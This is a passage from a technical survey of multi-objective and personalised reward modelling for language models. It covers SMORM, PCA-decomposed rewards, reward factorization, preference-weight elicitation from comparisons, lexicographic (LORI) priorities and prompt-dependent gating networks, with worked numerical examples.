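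Part of the gain presumably comes from the extra human judgements rather than the joint design. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues derived the comparisons from the ratings, so SMORM had no extra judgements. Its attribute head still scored 5.5 to 6.3 points higher on RewardBench than a model trained on the ratings alone, but the scores were only about 56%.

They also optimised policies on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. With two-billion-parameter reward models, GRM's gold score fell as best-of-n sampling drew more responses, a sign of over-optimisation, while SMORM's kept rising. With seven-billion-parameter reward models, neither GRM nor the ordinary model showed clear over-optimisation, but SMORM's gold scores were higher.

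Optimising against the ordinary reward model raised scores on only two of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, complexity and verbosity, whereas optimising against SMORM raised scores on all five. These scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, so they are weak evidence that the responses improved.

Comparisons also improved the attribute head. With a seven-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons raised the head's RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9. On pairs that should have the same style, the variance of the predicted difference in complexity fell from 1.29 to 0.11, while the variance for helpfulness fell only from 0.83 to 0.62. Errors about style therefore had less influence on the total.

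With a small added network to weight the attributes, the seven-billion-parameter SMORM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The scores are effectively tied, and SMORM used 40,000 extra comparisons. Wang and colleagues later reached 92.4 with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on all five HelpSteer2 ratings, so the baseline was not the best possible at that size. ArmoRM offers a fairer measure of the saving, since an eight-billion-parameter SMORM matched its score of 90.4 with 20,000 rated responses instead of 585,400.

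### Splitting choices into several directions

A developer without any ratings might still hope to find several objectives in ordinary choices. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, propose *decomposed reward models*, which they build in four steps:

1. They take 550,000 comparisons, describe each response with features from a frozen model, and subtract the rejected response's features from the chosen one's.
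2. They centre these differences so that their mean is zero, and compute their covariance matrix.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the matrix's eigenvectors. The first component is the direction in which the differences vary most, and each later one has the most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. Each component serves as a reward, and the main experiments keep 100.
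4. For a new user, they compute each component's average Bradley–Terry loss on a few of the user's choices. A component with loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(−L).

Three components with losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 would get weights of 49%, 33% and 18%. The method assumes that users differ along a few directions in which paired responses already vary. It saves the work of labeling attributes and needs only a handful of choices from a new user.

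However, the components depend very little on what people chose. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns a difference z into −z but leaves z zᵀ unchanged, so without centring, the covariance matrix would be the same even if every label were random. With centring, the labels affect the matrix only through the average preference that is subtracted. The components are therefore close to the eigenvectors of Σ, the matrix that measures directional coverage, and mainly describe how the paired responses differ.

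A direction v that is missing from the data cannot appear among the useful components. If no pair differs along v, then v has an eigenvalue of zero. PCA can still return v, or an arbitrary mixture of v with other missing directions, but it ranks them last. All components with positive variance are at right angles to v, so no weighting of them can reward a change along v. For example, if every answer in the dataset is equally cautious, a user who wants more caution cannot get it from these components, however many examples the user supplies.

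Components also may not match named objectives. In the earlier example, where standardised differences in accuracy and detail have a correlation of 0.9, PCA returns their sum and their contrast (accuracy minus detail), neither of which measures accuracy alone. A user who cares only about accuracy needs equal weights on both components, and a developer who drops the contrast because it varies little will reward detail as much as accuracy. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the developer has to consider both directions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check which attribute each component represents. In their tests on features from a two-billion-parameter model, the same component was the best of 100 for both user-friendliness and humour.

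They also give a mathematical argument that preference training finds such components, but it approximates 1 − σ(u) by 1/2 + cu and wrongly requires c to be positive. The correct value of c is −1/4, which makes a reward of zero the equation's only solution, so the support for the method comes from its results rather than from this argument.

| Features from | Test and number of examples | One trained head | 100 random heads | 100 components |
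|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | RPR, 5 | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RPR, 5 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2B reward model | RewardBench, 15 | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RewardBench, 15 | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B language model | RPR, 5 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

RPR tests context-dependent preferences such as humour and scientific rigour. The random heads are randomly drawn directions weighted with the same examples (the table gives the better of two kinds where both were tested). In the first row, they account for 72% of the improvement over a single trained head, so most of the gain there comes from adapting to the examples rather than from PCA. The PCA components mattered more with the plain language model, where random heads did worse than the trained head.

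### Shared directions and real users

In these tests, each "user" was a category such as humour, and every example came from that category. Real people have less tidy preferences. Other methods therefore learn the shared directions from choices labelled with each person's identity. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) both give person u the reward

r_u = w_uᵀφ

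where φ holds a few reward functions that everyone shares and w_u holds the person's weights. With 4,096 features and eight shared functions, a new user adds eight unknown numbers instead of 4,096.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tests whether the personal weights help, using a model that splits them into a population average and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Fitting a new user's deviation from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the population average, because the deviation fitted noise. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons also showed no benefit.

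The method can find personal differences when they are strong. In a synthetic population with opposing preferences, a person's own direction was 40 points more accurate than someone else's. The result for real data therefore suggests that the differences there were weak or had a form that these features and linear weights could not represent. Earlier evidence is also in doubt because a preprocessing bug affected the accuracies that LoRe's developers had published. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier methods for treating each user's weights as exact when a few choices leave them very uncertain.

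Even when personal weights improve predictions, the shared functions may not have a clear meaning. If weights can take any sign, a developer can replace the functions with any invertible mix of them and adjust everyone's weights to keep every prediction the same. Drago and colleagues found similar mixing with their four-label data in a simulated task with three objectives, where part of the penalty for hitting obstacles appeared in the learned scores for the other two.

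### Learning weights when the scores are known

The number of comparisons needed falls most if the developer already has a reliable score for each of the K objectives. Comparisons then have to determine only the K weights on those scores, and only the K − 1 ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove that on the order of K log(K/ε) comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal policy, where K is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in value that the user can notice. The user compares whole policies, answers without error when the difference exceeds ε, and otherwise calls them indistinguishable. The result assumes that the developer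 knows how actions affect outcomes and how much reward each objective gives. It also assumes that the user values a policy as a weighted sum of its objectives, with non-negative weights, and that there is a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective.

Suppose a direct policy scores 4 on accuracy and 1 on caution, while a careful policy scores 1 and 4. The user gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and caution a weight of 0.3, so the policies are worth 3.1 and 1.9 to the user, but the developer doesn't know these weights. A single comparison shows that the user prefers the direct policy, but not by how much. The developer therefore compares the careful policy with a lottery that gives the direct policy with probability α and does nothing otherwise. With ε = 0.05, the search goes as follows.

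| Chance of the direct policy, α | Value of the lottery | Value of the careful policy | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.10 | 1.90 | Lottery |
| 50% | 1.55 | 1.90 | Careful |
| 75% | 2.33 | 1.90 | Lottery |
| 62.5% | 1.94 | 1.90 | Indistinguishable |

The careful policy is therefore worth about 0.625 times as much as the direct one:

0.625 × (4w₁ + w₂) = w₁ + 4w₂

This gives w₁ = 2.25w₂, or weights of 0.69 and 0.31 when scaled to sum to one. After four comparisons, these estimates are within 0.01 of the true values. With more objectives, the developer finds additional policies whose scores are linearly independent, runs one search for each, and solves the equations together.

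People cannot easily compare two policies in the abstract, so Shao and colleagues show how to represent each policy by a small set of weighted examples of its behaviour. The weighted average of the examples' scores exactly matches the policy's score on each objective. With K objectives, each policy needs at most K + 1 examples, so a user would see up to three per policy when there are two objectives.

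The number of comparisons is small partly because the answers contain no random noise. The guaranteed loss shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so halving the loss requires a user who can notice differences one eighth as large, which the developer cannot achieve by asking more questions.

The "do nothing" option may be the least realistic assumption for a chatbot. Shao and colleagues suggest it could mean giving no answer, but a cautious user may prefer silence to a risky answer. If the user in the example values silence at 1 instead of 0, the lottery and the careful policy seem equally good at α = 0.43, and the equation gives accuracy a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.70. The objective scores can also be wrong. If the "caution" score really measures length, the method will estimate how much the user values length and label it caution.

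### When one objective can veto another

All the methods so far add up objectives, so a large enough gain on one can make up for any loss on another. But some people may reject an unsafe answer no matter how helpful it is, and consider helpfulness only when the answers are about equally safe.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a method called LORI that learns such priorities from comparisons. Each reward r_i has a threshold ε_i for differences that matter. The probability that A is significantly better than B on objective i is

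σ(α_i × (r_i(A) − r_i(B) − ε_i))

where α_i measures the consistency of the choices. The same formula with A and B swapped gives the probability that B is significantly better, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. A wins overall if it is significantly better on the first objective, or if it ties there and is significantly better on the second, and so on.

Suppose α is 5 and both thresholds are 1. If A is ten points more helpful but two points less safe, B is significantly safer with probability 99%, so helpfulness hardly affects which answer wins. If A is only 0.2 points less safe, the answers usually tie on safety and A wins 98% of the time.

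A large weight on safety can imitate a veto in some cases. If safety and helpfulness both have levels from 0 to 4, any safety weight more than four times the helpfulness weight makes one level of safety outweigh any difference in helpfulness. But on continuous scales, no single score can represent a strict priority for safety. Preferences can also form cycles if safety takes priority only when the gap exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1 and each step from A to B to C gains 0.6 points of safety but loses two points of helpfulness, people prefer A to B and B to C for their helpfulness, but prefer C to A because it is 1.2 points safer.

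Hüyük and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to 2.45 million preferences inferred from liver allocations in the United States. They estimated each patient's need for a transplant and the extra days of life it would give. In the additive model, each day of need is worth about 1.6 days of benefit, whatever the size of the gap in need. In LORI's model, almost no benefit can compensate for a gap in need of more than 65 days. If one patient's need is greater by 100 days, the additive model still ranks a second patient first if the transplant would give that patient at least 160 or so more days of life than it would give the first, while LORI's model almost always ranks the patient with greater need first.

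| Extra benefit to the less urgent patient | Chance of choosing that patient, additive | Chance of choosing that patient, LORI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 59% | 38% |
| 1,000 days | 99.9% | 40% |

LORI's model fits how US hospitals receive organ offers, which depend on how sick patients are, not how much they would benefit. This example shows how the models' interpretations differ, but Hüyük and colleagues do not report which model predicted the allocations better. In a simulation of cancer treatment where the true preferences followed a priority order, LORI predicted 92.4% of choices correctly from 1,000 comparisons, while a model with a single reward predicted 89.1%.

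A priority order saves data because the developer does not need to measure exchange rates between objectives, and because the first few objectives decide most choices. But comparisons then provide little information about lower-priority objectives. If 10% of pairs tie on safety, only those pairs provide information about helpfulness. If 10% of those also tie on helpfulness, only 1% of all pairs provide information about the third objective. Developers can get more information about lower-priority objectives by choosing pairs that are equally safe.

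If the developer wrongly assumes a veto, the policy will give up a lot of helpfulness for safety gains just above the threshold, and may refuse reasonable requests. If the developer wrongly assumes addition, the policy can offset a safety violation with a sufficiently helpful response. Optimisation can find such responses even if test pairs rarely include them.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

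Reward models with prompt-dependent weights, like ArmoRM, still add up weighted objective scores, but a small *gating network* sets the weights for each prompt. This assumes that the objective scores mean the same thing for every prompt and that similar prompts need similar weights. If both hold, the developer doesn't need enough comparisons to fit each kind of prompt separately. Zhang and colleagues trained such a network for their eight-billion-parameter SMORM on 80,000 comparisons, whereas ArmoRM's was trained on about a million.

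The network can still learn the wrong weights for prompts where the paired answers differ too little on an objective. If all the paired answers to medical questions are equally cautious, the network has to infer the weight on caution from other prompts. If it gives caution the same low weight as in programming questions, where caution rarely matters, the reward model will reward careless medical advice.

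Gating networks can also put nearly all the weight on one score for every prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026), which describes a reward model that combines several "perspectives" on a response, adds a penalty when the weights become too concentrated:

λ × max(0, η − H)²

H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal, and η is the minimum entropy that avoids a penalty. With five perspectives, equal weights have an entropy of 1.61. If one perspective has 96% of the weight and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.22. With η = 1, the penalty would be about 0.6λ. But some prompts, such as a mathematics problem where correctness matters far more than anything else, may need concentrated weights. For these prompts, the penalty pushes the model towards rewarding properties that people would ignore.
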